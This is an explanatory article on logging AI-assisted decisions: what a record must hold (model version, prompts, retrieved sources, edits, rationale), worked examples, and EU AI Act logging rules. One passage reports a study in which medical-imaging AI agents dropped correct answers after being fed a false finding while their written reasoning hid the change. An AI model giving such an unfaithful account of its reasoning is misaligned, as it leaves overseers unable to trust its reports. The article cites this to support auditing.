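# Decision records for AI-assisted choices: logging model inputs, sources and human reasons

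## What is a decision record for AI-assisted choices, and what is it for?

A decision record for an AI-assisted choice is a file on one decision that a person made with help from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. It contains the system's inputs and outputs, the sources behind its answer, the person's reasons, and the decision itself. Typically, an official, executive or military commander asks a language model (a program that generates text, such as ChatGPT or Claude) to summarise a situation or compare options, reads the briefing, and decides.

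Governments already use AI to help make decisions. UK technology minister Ian Murray said in a written answer, published by Parallel Parliament as *Ministers* (2026), that departments have guidance on prompting AI to draft submissions, the papers ministers use to make decisions. He said officials must read each draft through and check its sources. Peter Kyle, a former technology secretary, used ChatGPT for policy advice, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026).

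The record has two parts, a log and a rationale. Software writes the log automatically as events happen, recording, for example, that a user sent a particular question to a model at 10.42, that the system fetched four documents, and what text the model returned. A human writes the rationale, which gives the reasons for the decision. The log can preserve details that nobody would remember or think to note, but however detailed it is, it doesn't contain those reasons. The rationale can, but only as far as the writer knows them and is willing to write them down.

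Brandes (2026) points out in *Record Sufficiency* that organisations tend to keep the evidence and the outcome but lose the step between them, including which rule somebody applied, to what material, and with what limits. In one of his invented cases, an advertising campaign team asks to use an image on a web page and in paid social media. The licence covers only the web page, so the reviewer releases the image for that use alone. If the file holds just the word "released", the next reader will probably take the image as cleared for anything. Brandes sets two conditions for a sufficient record. Its contents must be true, and an outsider with only the record and the material it refers to must be able to explain the decision, tell how far others may rely on it, work it out again (or see why that is impossible), and challenge it. He considers an ordinary event log enough when nothing was unsettled,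 because then nobody decided anything.

### How an AI briefing comes about

Suppose a transport ministry official has to advise the minister on closing an old bridge to lorries, and asks the ministry's AI assistant for help. Several things shape the page the minister receives.

- **The model version.** This is the exact set of weights (the numbers that training has fixed) and settings that produces the answer. A product name may cover many versions, and the supplier can replace one with another overnight.
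- **The system prompt.** The ministry or the supplier has given the model standing instructions, for example to keep answers under a page and to err on the side of safety. The official may never have seen them.
- **The user prompt.** This is the official's own question. "What are the risks of keeping the bridge open?" invites a different briefing from "Should we close the bridge?"
- **Retrieval.** The system searches the ministry's documents and places a handful of passages in front of the model. A report that the search ranks too low might as well not exist.
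- **The output.** The model generates its text piece by piece, usually with some randomness, so that the same question can bring a different answer an hour later.
- **Human editing.** The official cuts the text to length, drops a caveat, firms up a verb and pastes the result into the submission.

All of this makes up the advisory pipeline, and the finished page shows very little of it. A recommendation to close the bridge might be worded the same whether it came from last year's inspection, an outdated report that happened to rank first, the instruction to err on the side of safety, or the official's deletion of the caveat. Footnotes help only a little, because they list what the text cites but not what the system fetched and ignored, or never found. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) sketches cases at a bank and a clinic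 where the missing details are scattered across configuration files and email threads.

An investigator also cannot rely on the model's account of its reasoning alone. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports a small audit of AI agents that read medical images with the help of other software tools. The researchers let an agent commit to an answer and then gave it a false finding. Agents abandoned correct answers, and the researchers found evidence that the agents' written reasoning did not disclose the change. The audit was a pilot in one field, but it gives a reason to log what a model received as well as what it wrote.

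Human corrections also disappear from the record. In *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record*, Hopkins draws on a career in British policing and safeguarding. He worries about careful reviewers who fix an error in an AI summary and move on without recording the change. The file then looks the same as if the summary had been right from the start, so the organisation cannot tell whether the tool is reliable or staff are correcting its mistakes. He also notes that a summary with no false statements can still mislead by turning a witness's hesitation into confident administrative prose, and that the next person to open the file tends to start from the summary without checking the source.

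### Automation bias

That last habit is a case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. The concept comes from aviation research. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka separates two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid failed to flag it. They make a commission error when they follow the aid's instruction without checking it against other information, or despite contradictory information.

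In the bridge example, the official commits an omission error if the briefing leaves out a recent crack survey and she doesn't think to look for one. She makes a commission error if the briefing gives a wrong load limit and she adopts it even though the correct figure is on her desk. Skitka's students, flying a simple simulated aircraft, made many errors of both kinds, although those with the aid still did somewhat better overall than those without. A useful tool can therefore still cause automation bias, which is part of why the bias is hard to notice.

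Automation bias also occurs outside cockpits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Fluent, assured prose could plausibly make the bias worse by conveying more confidence than the content deserves, but the clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly.

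Errors of commission are easier to trace in the record than errors of omission. When the model gives a wrong figure, the logged output contains it, and another file contains the right one. An omission error leaves a gap in both halves of the record, because the official cannot give reasons about a survey she never heard of. An investigator can find it only by comparing the list of retrieved documents with the documents that existed at the time. A log entry showing that a human approved the text also proves little, since its timestamp is evidence that someone was present, which is different from evidence of judgement. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) warns against confusing the two.

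### Three purposes, three sets of contents

Advocates say decision records make the decider think, let investigators reconstruct what happened, and justify the decision to courts and the public. These purposes require contents that overlap less than one might expect, so a single form may not serve all three well.

If the aim is better thinking, writing the record matters more than keeping it. The official should write before she decides, and perhaps before she reads the AI's answer. She should put down the options she is rejecting, what would change her mind and what she expects to happen. She doesn't need to note the model version for this purpose, and any benefit from the writing would remain even if she threw the page away. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *AI System Documentation* (2024) makes a related claim, that documentation makes people who build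 AI systems more reflective about the effects of AI. Keeping the page is also useful once the outcome is known, because people then tend to feel that they "knew it all along" and selectively recall the information that fits, a pattern that Roese and Vohs review in *Hindsight Bias*. A note written before the event can show them where their expectations were wrong.

To reconstruct a bad decision, investigators rely on the log for the model version, both prompts, the retrieved passages, the unedited output, every later edit and the time of each step. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) says that durable logs, documented provenance, verifiable versions and a preserved working context would help in nearly every kind of inquiry into an AI system, and that outside investigators often depend on the AI provider's goodwill for such evidence. Hopkins would keep the AI's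 draft beside the edited text and count serious corrections across many files as near misses, because together they may reveal a pattern that no single file shows. The rationale contributes less, since a person can't write down a system prompt she never saw, but it can point investigators to the part of the briefing that mattered to her.

A record meant to justify a decision needs different contents: the facts the decider accepted, the rule she applied and why it fits those facts, her authority to apply it, and where an affected person can object. A judge who knows only that a certain model ran at 10.42 cannot tell whether the law allowed the ministry to close the bridge. In its guidance *What goes into an explanation?*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, expects organisations to tell the person affected how and why they reached an AI-assisted judgement if a human played a meaningful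 part in it. US courts look to the grounds an agency gave when it acted, and Brandes concludes from this that the decider should make the record when issuing the decision. Even if a later account is accurate, a reader cannot tell it from a rationalisation.

A form with the right fields does not guarantee any of this. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give a statement of reasons when they restrict a user's content. Brandes examined 25 of these statements, each from a different platform. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the content fell under the rule the platform had cited, and on a stricter reading the number rose to 24. The sample is small, and a language model did the coding, which Brandes checked. Still, the law requires these statements and lists what they must contain, and most of them left out the step a user would want to dispute.

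Whatever a decision record contains, a check that reads only the record gives the same result for a true record and a false one of the same form. Confirming the truth requires outside evidence, either the cited documents or a second record kept by someone the decision-maker does not control. This is a good reason to keep the human rationale separate from the log. If an official writes that she studied the full inspection report but the log shows that she opened only the AI summary, comparing the two reveals the discrepancy. The comparison is worth much less if she could have edited the log.

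### Where the idea comes from

Both parts of the record have precedents, the oldest of which is the official file. In a text that Oregon State University reprints as *Bureaucracy*, the German sociologist Max Weber described the modern office as based on written documents that officials preserve in original or draft form. Another precedent is the audit trail in accounting, a dated series of entries that lets an outsider trace a figure back to its origin. NTIA pointed to the retention rules of the US tax and securities authorities as a useful reference for deciding how long to keep AI documentation.

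Decision records are most readily compared to flight recorders. David Warren, a scientist at Australia's Aeronautical Research Laboratory, saw a miniature tape recorder at a trade fair at about the time the first jet airliner, the Comet, had a run of unexplained crashes. He realised that a recorder in the cockpit would preserve what the crew said up to the moment of an accident, and his team had a demonstration model by 1957. According to the Defence Science and Technology Group's *Black box flight recorder*, the Australian authorities did not approve the device, and Australia became the first country to require cockpit voice recording only after an unexplained crash at Mackay in 1960 and a judge's order. In *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), Winfield and colleagues applied the idea to robots, with an "ethical black box" that would store sensor readings, movements and the high-level decisions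 of the robot's AI.

The analogy is weaker when it comes to how long data is kept. A flight recorder typically overwrites its data after 17 to 25 hours, and a car's event recorder may hold only 30 seconds. That is enough for a crash, which is obvious when it happens, but bad advice may take years to discover.

The practice of recording the rationale comes from a different set of habits. British emergency commanders keep decision logs. JESIP's *Joint Decision Logging* (2022) advises them to enter every decision and its reasons at the first reasonable opportunity, explain any delay of more than a few minutes, and strike out mistakes with a single initialled line so that they stay legible. Software teams write short "architecture decision records" on major design choices and keep the superseded ones. Some individuals keep a journal of their decisions and the predictions behind them, which a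 textbook from the Online Consortium of Oklahoma recommends as a way to counter overconfidence. When people also use advice from an AI, possibly nobody involved has seen the model's instructions or the sources it used.

### Who proposes such records, and for which decisions

Current proposals come from computer scientists, lawyers, archivists and practitioners, and they differ mainly in which decisions they would cover. Hopkins would require the AI's draft whenever a file may affect someone's rights, services, benefits, care or legal status. Under the National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies*, an agency should keep more of the prompts, inputs and sources the more it relies on an AI system to decide, but can discard most everyday prompts. For United States agencies, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*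 (2026) proposes adding a compulsory "Model and System Dossier" to the administrative record, the material a court uses to review an agency's decision. The dossier would state what the system is for, whether it advises or decides, and whether a human reviews every output, only flagged cases or none. Because it describes a system, the dossier would complement a record of a particular decision but could not replace it.

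In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose decision records for the AI laboratories themselves. Laboratories would record every consequential decision before anyone acts on it. The record would cover who supplied the evidence, who objected and in what words, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision, and what happened afterwards. The public would see a summary with the decision-maker's name, and a supervisor would see the rest, including the names of objectors. The records would start well before a product's release, with choices such as which incidents to class as minor. The authors concede that a record by itself brings only answerability, meaning that somebody has to explain the decision. For accountability, the explanation must be able to lead to a correction or a sanction.

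Members of the public have also begun to ask for the AI's part of the record. In June 2026, New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation answered an official information request for the AI prompts behind one of its reports, and later published the reply as *OIA Response* (2026).

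## What must a record contain to reconstruct an AI-assisted briefing?

The New Zealand requester asked for the prompts behind a report. Prompts help, but reconstructing a briefing takes about a dozen fields. Software can fill in most of them. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) lists what a log can hold, including model inputs, model outputs, replies from other software, and details such as timestamps and error codes.

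### The fields

The record must contain the supplier's exact identifier for the model version, not the product name. It must also contain the full system prompt and every user prompt in order, including follow-up questions. An official who gets a cautious answer and types "make the case for suspension more strongly" has changed the advice, and this can be seen only in the full conversation. People can't be relied on to remember what they typed. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of programmers who run several AI sessions at once, one participant returned to the first window and could neither remember nor find what they had told the assistant there.

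Sampling settings show how much chance entered the answer. A language model scores each possible next piece of text and turns the scores into probabilities using a setting called temperature. At temperature *T*, a piece with score *z* has a probability proportional to e^(*z*/*T*). Suppose "suspend" scores 2 and "maintain" scores 1. At a temperature of 1, the model picks "suspend" about 2.7 times as often as "maintain". At 0.5 the ratio is about 7.4, and near zero the model almost always picks "suspend". If the temperature was high, the official may have received one of several quite different answers.

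To show what the model was given, the record should hold the text of each retrieved passage, the document it came from, the document's date, the time of retrieval and a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text that changes if the text changes). An investigator can use the hash to check whether the report now in the archive is the one the system fetched. The ministry needs to keep the text as well, because a deleted text can't be recovered from its hash.

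Tool calls are requests the model sends to other software, for example to search a sanctions list. The record must include both the request and the reply, because a search for a misspelt name returns no matches and looks like a clean result. Stored memory is text that an assistant carries over from earlier conversations, and it can explain why two officials who ask the same question get different advice. Memory changes with use, so the log must include a copy from the time the official asked.

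Together, the raw output and the human edits show who wrote each sentence. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) includes a sample record that also gives a reason for each correction. In the example, software proposes a broken sensor as the cause of a machine fault. A reviewer rejects one argument for that diagnosis because its source document excludes the serial number in question, adds that replacing the sensor did not fix the fault, and authorises a different diagnosis. Each step is a numbered entry with the reviewer's identity and a one-line reason, and the record keeps the software's scores from before and after the corrections.

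The remaining fields cover the decision itself. The decision field records exactly what somebody decided, because "suspend" might mean stopping one shipment or all of them. The rationale field records why. Names show who asked, who edited and who decided, and times show whether the decider could have read what she relied on. If a ten-page briefing arrived at 16.02 and she approved it at 16.04, she probably didn't read it.

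The record of a briefing can cite a separate document for facts about the system as a whole, so nobody needs to copy them into every file. DoD's *Architectural Decision Record (ADR)*, a template from the US defence department, is one format for such a document. A team choosing an AI tool uses it to state the model and version, where it runs, and why the team chose it. The template also has tick-boxes for tracking model versions and for logging prompts and outputs.

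### A worked example: suspending an export licence

In this invented case, a trade ministry has licensed a company to sell 100 thermal cameras to another country's border police. The company has delivered 40 when a newspaper reports that soldiers in that country are using such cameras. The ministry has to decide whether to suspend the licence. Moreno, a licensing officer, asks the ministry's AI assistant for a briefing and sends an edited version to Lindqvist, the director. The completed record might look like this.

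| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Ministry assistant, supplier's identifier "brief-2026-09-14" |
| System prompt | Version 12, full text attached. Includes: "State likelihood and confidence separately." |
| User prompts | 10.42: "Is there evidence that cameras sold under licence 7731 have reached the army?" 10.51: "Draft a recommendation for the director." |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7 |
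| Retrieved passages (texts and hashes attached; all fetched at 10.42) | A: licence conditions, 3 February 2025. B: embassy note, 11 June 2026, inspectors counted 38 of 40 cameras. C: newspaper article, 2 November 2026, with an undated photograph of a soldier holding a camera. D: country risk assessment, 2023 |
| Tool calls | 10.43: sanctions list search for the border police, full name. Reply: no match |
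| Stored memory | "User prefers firm recommendations", saved 20 August 2026 |
| Raw output (10.52) | "Diversion to the army is likely. Confidence in this judgement is low, because it rests mainly on one undated photograph. In June, inspectors could not find two cameras. Recommend suspending further shipments until a new inspection." |
| Human edits | 11.20, Moreno: deleted the second sentence. Reason given: "length" |
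| Decision | Suspend all further shipments for 60 days and ask the embassy to inspect |
| Rationale (Lindqvist, 15.05) | "Condition 4 allows suspension where diversion is likely. The photograph and the two missing cameras persuade me. A warning letter would not stop the shipment due on 1 December. If inspectors find all 40 cameras, I will lift the suspension." |
| Objections and reversibility | Osei, legal adviser, 14.30: "One article is thin." The ministry can lift the suspension within a day |
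| Names and times | Moreno asked and edited. Lindqvist decided at 15.10 on 9 November 2026 |

The row on objections and reversibility follows the scheme that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for AI laboratories.

Two months later, the exporter proves that the photograph dates from 2023, before it had delivered any cameras. The record shows that the model had flagged the weakness, Moreno cut the warning to save space, and Lindqvist relied on the photograph without having seen the warning. Anyone who had only the page Lindqvist read would probably blame the model, because that page contains just a confident sentence about likely diversion. The ministry would do more good by changing how staff shorten drafts than by changing its supplier.

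The note about firm recommendations may have pushed the model towards suspension, but its presence in the file doesn't prove that it did. The record also doesn't show whether Lindqvist opened the article herself in response to Osei's objection.

### Approvals and waivers as logged events

The file on licence 7731 begins when Moreno types her question, but an investigator may also want to know why the ministry was using that model with that system prompt, and who allowed it. Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail that covers this earlier history. It runs from the choice of a base model through fine-tuning (further training on an organisation's own data), testing and deployment to monitoring and incidents.

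Small programs at each stage send events to a common store. Every event has the same core fields: an identifier, the time, the system, the person or program that acted, the event type, and labels for the relevant model, dataset and deployment. Because events share these labels, a reader can find, for example, every change to the assistant's system prompt between two dates.

Human decisions go into the same sequence as the technical events. An approval might authorise a dataset or a new model version. A risk waiver permits a departure from a standard control, within stated limits of time or scope. Staff can also enter formal statements, for example that the tests are complete. Each entry includes an owner, the rationale or statement, what it applies to, any conditions, and the supporting documents. Suppose the ministry normally tests a new model version for two weeks, but its head of technology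 waives the test because the supplier is about to withdraw the old version. The waiver would soon be hard to find in an email, so it is logged between the change of model and Moreno's briefing, with a name and a reason. A sector can add its own rules, such as requiring an approval before any deployment.

Ojewale and colleagues also wrote a small open-source library that does this with few changes to existing code, which shows that the trail is feasible to build. They leave to later research whether auditors would use the trail well and whether its existence would change anyone's behaviour. They also state that a trail establishes the order of events but not their causes.

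Their preference for metadata over raw text could make a briefing hard to reconstruct. To protect privacy, the component that monitors a running model stores hashes of requests and responses, with at most a short preview, while fuller logs may be kept elsewhere under tighter access. If the ministry deleted those logs after a month, it could still use a hash to check whether a surviving copy matched the original, but not to recover the model's advice. For consequential briefings, the ministry therefore has to keep the full text of the requests and responses somewhere.

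### Linking sources, actions and people

*PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, supplies a vocabulary for recording how events connect, which a chronological list doesn't show. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as the newspaper article or the draft. An activity happens over time, such as generating the draft or editing it. An agent, such as a person, an organisation or a piece of software, bears some responsibility for an activity. Standard relations join them: an activity *used* an entity, an entity *was generated by* an activity, an agent *was associated with* an activity or *acted on behalf of* another agent. An investigator can follow these relations back from the page on Lindqvist's desk, through Moreno's edit, to the raw output, and then to the model's run and passages A to D.

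W3C distinguishes between using a thing and deriving something from it. If a painter mixes a colour but never applies it to the canvas, the painting doesn't derive from that paint. Similarly, the model's run used the 2023 risk assessment, but the log doesn't establish that the recommendation derived from it. The standard doesn't specify how to determine derivation. A careful record therefore states that the system gave the model a passage, and calls the passage a basis for the advice only if there is further evidence.

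Ministries need similar care when recording who was responsible. Under W3C's definition, an agent who delegates to another keeps some responsibility for the outcome. But software can also be an agent, so a ministry could draw a diagram that ends at "the assistant" without naming a person.

Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) extended the vocabulary in *PROV-AGENT* to cover prompts, model settings, tool runs and responses. They tried it on a metal 3D-printing process under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in which an AI system chooses the controls for each layer partly from its earlier choices, so one mistake can affect thousands of layers. Their graph lets a user trace a faulty layer back to the prompt and data behind it, or follow an error forward to everything it affected. The evaluation was preliminary, and the live link between the sensors and the simulation did not yet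 exist. Still, once the photograph is discredited, a ministry could use the same forward search to look for every other briefing that used the article.

### What US intelligence analysts must document

The closest working model for recording sources comes from American intelligence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence oversees the US intelligence agencies and sets rules for analytic reports. Its Directive 206 of 2015, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires an endnote whenever the text cites a source directly or a judgement depends on one. The note has nine elements: its own classification marking, the originator, a unique identifier, the title, the date, the page, the classification of the information taken, the classification of the whole source, and a description of the source's quality. That description may cover the source's age, accuracy,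 possible bias and possible deception. The directive also strongly encourages a summary of the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole.

This gives much more information about source quality than a retrieval log, which would list the embassy note and the newspaper article side by side as two passages. But it covers fewer sources, because under Directive 206, analysts are to avoid exhaustive lists. They may add background sources separately, but not merely to show how widely they searched. An investigator therefore still needs the log to find passages that the model ignored.

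Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets seven bands of likelihood, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5 per cent) to "almost certain" (95 to 99 per cent), with "likely" covering 55 to 80 per cent. It treats confidence separately, as a measure of how good the evidence and logic behind a judgement are. Analysts may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. Because the invented briefing followed this rule, Moreno could delete the confidence level with a single edit and leave the likelihood looking complete. A record form with separate boxes for likelihood and confidence would make that harder. The directive also requires analysts to distinguish information from assumptions and judgements, to consider alternative explanations, and to say whether a major judgement has changed since their last report.

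ODNI has since extended this system to AI. According to Federal News Network, a standard signed on 2 December 2024 covers how analysts should cite generative AI. Pangea Research explains that the standard treats an AI tool as a source, so a citation must let the reader judge what the tool contributed and how far to trust it. The version, prompt and settings affect both. Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), required agencies to keep data traceable between AI inputs and outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". Where relevant, agencies must also design their AI so that staff can meet Directives 203 and 206. Staff remain accountable for the analysis. An agency that waives a minimum risk practice must normally report the waiver within three days.

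ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still lists these directives, although ODNI says its policies are under review. Later amendments to Directive 203 mainly concern its ombudsman and annual training. For a ministry, the main limit of the two older directives is that they document advice but don't require the policymaker who reads a report to record why she acted on it.

### Storage is cheap and reading is not

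Storing all this text costs very little. Models process text in tokens, which average about four characters of English, or about four bytes. If the prompts, passages, tool replies and output for one briefing total 200,000 tokens, they take up about 0.8 megabytes. Ten thousand such briefings a year take up about 8 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

Scanned documents and images take more space to store. Logs of AI agents do too, because agents work through many steps and often resend all the earlier text to the model at each one. If an agent sends an average of 100,000 tokens in each of 1,000 steps, a log that saves every copy takes up about 400 megabytes. Ten thousand such runs would take up about 4 terabytes, which is still a modest amount for a government department. Saving each passage once and referring to it by its hash would reduce that considerably.

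A file of 200,000 tokens is roughly 150,000 words, which takes ten hours to read at 250 words a minute. To read all 10,000 files in full, the ministry would need more than 60 people doing nothing else all year. It can keep nearly everything, within the limits set by privacy and secrecy, but it has to choose which files anyone examines. Fields that a reviewer can search or sort, such as the type of decision, the model version and the size of the human edit, help with that choice and take up only a few bytes.

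### What escapes capture

The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) compares logging methods by where, what and how they log. Many gaps in a decision record arise because AI advice reaches officials in places where nothing records it.

If Moreno pastes the embassy note into a chatbot on her own phone, using a private account, the ministry's log contains no record of it, whatever her motive. Formal rules can also leave gaps in the record. Most of Directive 505, including its traceability rule, doesn't apply to free public AI tools that an agency uses lawfully, unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else.

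AI features inside office software are easier to miss. An email program may show a summary above a long message, and a word processor may offer to finish a sentence or tighten a paragraph. The official may type no prompt and not know which model was involved. If she pastes the summary into the briefing, it may be logged as a human edit, leaving the record incomplete and wrongly naming her as the author of machine-written text. A ministry could ask its suppliers to record each use of these features in the same log, or switch the features off for staff who draft formal advice.

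Spoken advice leaves no text. An adviser might run a question through the assistant and give the director the gist on the way to a meeting. Directive 206 partly addresses this problem for intelligence reports. When analysts cite a phone conversation, chat or briefing that no system stores, their agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. This works only if somebody cites the conversation. The ministry's equivalent would be for Lindqvist to record in her rationale who told her what, and whether it came from an AI system.

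Long agent runs pose the opposite problem, because the log may be complete but too hard for a reader to follow. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) notes that runs range from a handful of calls to thousands of steps, sometimes with several parallel branches. Different components and the model's provider may also hold separate parts of what the agent saw, so reconstructing it takes work even when every part survives. Ojewale and colleagues expect auditors to need tools that summarise the events and flag anomalies. If such a tool is a language model, its summary is also AI advice, and a reviewer who relies on it should log that too.

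## What logging does the EU AI Act require of those who use high-risk systems?

The logging duties in the European Union's AI Act apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and they begin in December 2027 at the earliest. These systems must be able to log events, and the bodies that supply or use them must keep the logs for at least six months. The duties cover much less than the file on licence 7731 contains. The Act has no general rule that anyone must save the prompts, the sources or a person's reasons for each decision.

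### Who has to do what

The Act divides logging duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. When a company sells a benefits agency a system that scores claims, the company is the provider and the agency is the deployer. An agency that commissions a system and runs it under its own name is both the provider and the deployer.

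Four articles contain the logging duties, and all four appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 13 requires instructions for use that describe, where relevant, how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs the system generates, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer. Both must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep them with the records that financial services law already requires.

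Providers and deployers have to keep only the logs "under their control". Suppose the scoring system runs on the company's servers and the agency's staff see only a score. The company then probably controls most of the logs, so Article 26(6) requires the agency to keep very little. Article 13 requires the company to describe how to collect logs, but that description doesn't give the agency the logs themselves. The agency would be wise to secure access to them in the purchase contract, before anyone disputes a decision.

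### What the logs are for

Under Article 12(2), the logs should help to identify situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. The logs should also help the provider to monitor its product after sale and the deployer to monitor the system in use. Under Article 26(5), a deployer that has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and stop using it.

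These requirements are product safety law. They are meant to help check whether the system is working as it should, much as a car maker needs to know whether the brakes on its cars are failing. They are not meant to explain a decision to the person it affected, although a log may help with that.

The article also does not specify what most logs must contain. aai-institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide to the requirement, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. A provider could argue that times, error codes, version changes and statistics on the scores are enough to show whether its system is drifting. That log would be little use to a claimant who wants to know how the system assessed her file.

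Remote biometric identification is the exception. These systems identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. For them, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* sets out, the log must at least be able to record:

- the date and time at which each use started and ended
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data for which the search led to a match
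- the identity of the people who verified the result

The last item exists because two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive that requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate.

Even this list has gaps. It requires logging the input only when the system finds a match, so if the system fails to recognise a wanted person, the log need not include the image. Such omission errors are the hardest to trace. The log must also identify the people who confirmed a match, but it need not include their reasons for thinking the two faces were the same.

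The Act's closest equivalent to a decision record applies only to systems that identify people remotely after the event, such as from recorded footage. Article 26(10) requires each use of such a system to be documented in the relevant police file, and regulators can ask to see that documentation. Investigators who use one to search for a particular suspect or convicted person also need approval from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to judicial review. They must request approval beforehand or within 48 hours, unless they are making an initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts linked to the offence.

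### What the Act leaves out

For other high-risk systems, Articles 12, 13, 19 and 26 do not require a log of prompts, retrieved passages or the full output. A provider may decide that it needs some of these to meet the three purposes, and faults in a system built on a language model would be hard to investigate without them. But the decision is the provider's, and two providers could reasonably decide differently.

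The Act imposes no general duty to record the reasons for a decision. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Providers and deployers can meet these requirements even if a caseworker never records why she accepted a score.

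Other documents that the Act requires describe the system or the plan for using it. Before first use, public bodies must assess the effect of most Annex III systems on fundamental rights and describe how they will arrange human oversight. This assessment records what the agency intended, which may differ from what a caseworker did in a particular case. Article 86 gives some affected people a right to an explanation, but that duty is separate from logging.

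### Which decisions are covered

The Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. The first is systems that are products, or safety components of products, and need an outside safety assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. The second is systems intended for the uses listed in Annex III, which cover eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts and democratic processes. A system that helps decide whether someone gets a job, a university place, a loan, asylum or a welfare payment may therefore have to keep logs.

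The logging duties depend on the system's intended use, and many major decisions involve none of the uses listed in Annex III. A cabinet can rely on AI briefings to set a budget, close schools in an epidemic or impose sanctions without triggering the duties, but a college that uses AI to score entrance exams does trigger them. The Act wouldn't require a log if a company's board closed a factory on a chatbot's advice. If the personnel department then used an AI system to choose which workers to dismiss, Annex III would cover that use.

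Neither of the invented cases from earlier counts as high-risk. The assistant that summarises papers about a bridge isn't a safety component of the road network, and export licences don't appear in Annex III. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, uses tools that score applications for public permits or licences as its example of bias in "other" AI systems, meaning those outside the high-risk class. It states that such bias can still restrict people's rights.

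The Act doesn't cover military commanders, because Article 2(3) excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of body is involved. A private contractor that analyses targets for an army is therefore also exempt. If a police force also uses the contractor's software for ordinary criminal investigations, that use isn't exempt, because the software is no longer used exclusively for those purposes.

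Article 6(3) also exempts an Annex III system from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the decision. This can apply when the system performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human assessment. The provider makes that judgement, and must document it and register the system. A provider might well claim the exemption for a tool that only summarises benefit claims. But the tool may not qualify. Hopkins observes that the next person to open a file tends to start from the summary, so a summary that leaves out a claimant's illness can settle her case. A system that profiles people never qualifies, so a tool that uses personal data to score how likely each claimant is to commit fraud is high-risk.

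A general-purpose chatbot that can draft emails, translate letters and summarise reports isn't an Annex III system just because an agency subscribes to it. But under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. If the agency sets the chatbot up to rank benefit claims, it becomes responsible for building in adequate logging. The chatbot's maker must normally help the agency, unless the maker has clearly specified that its product is not to be turned into a high-risk system. An official who informally prompts the chatbot to rank claims may not realise that doing so has legal consequences.

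### The delay to 2027 and 2028

As of December 2026, none of these logging duties applies. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards and guidance, and to unprepared national authorities. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Commission wanted to tie the start to a finding that the standards and compliance tools were available. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again.

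Many systems will have longer to comply. If a provider lawfully puts at least one unit of a type and model on the market before the relevant date, later units of the same type and model need not comply unless the design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030. If a benefits agency buys an established scoring system in 2028, the Act might therefore not require it to start keeping the system's logs until August 2030.

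The regulation doesn't change the wording of Articles 12, 13, 19 or 26. But for AI in certain regulated products, the Commission can now limit the duties in Articles 12, 13 and 19 where other EU product law gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify where those limits apply. The power doesn't cover Article 26, so the deployer's duty to keep logs is unchanged.

Machinery moves to a separate regime under the EU's machinery law. The Commission must add requirements to that law based on a list of AI Act articles that includes Articles 12 and 19 but not Article 26. A factory that uses an AI-controlled press may therefore have no duty to keep logs, even if the press can record them and its manufacturer must keep them.

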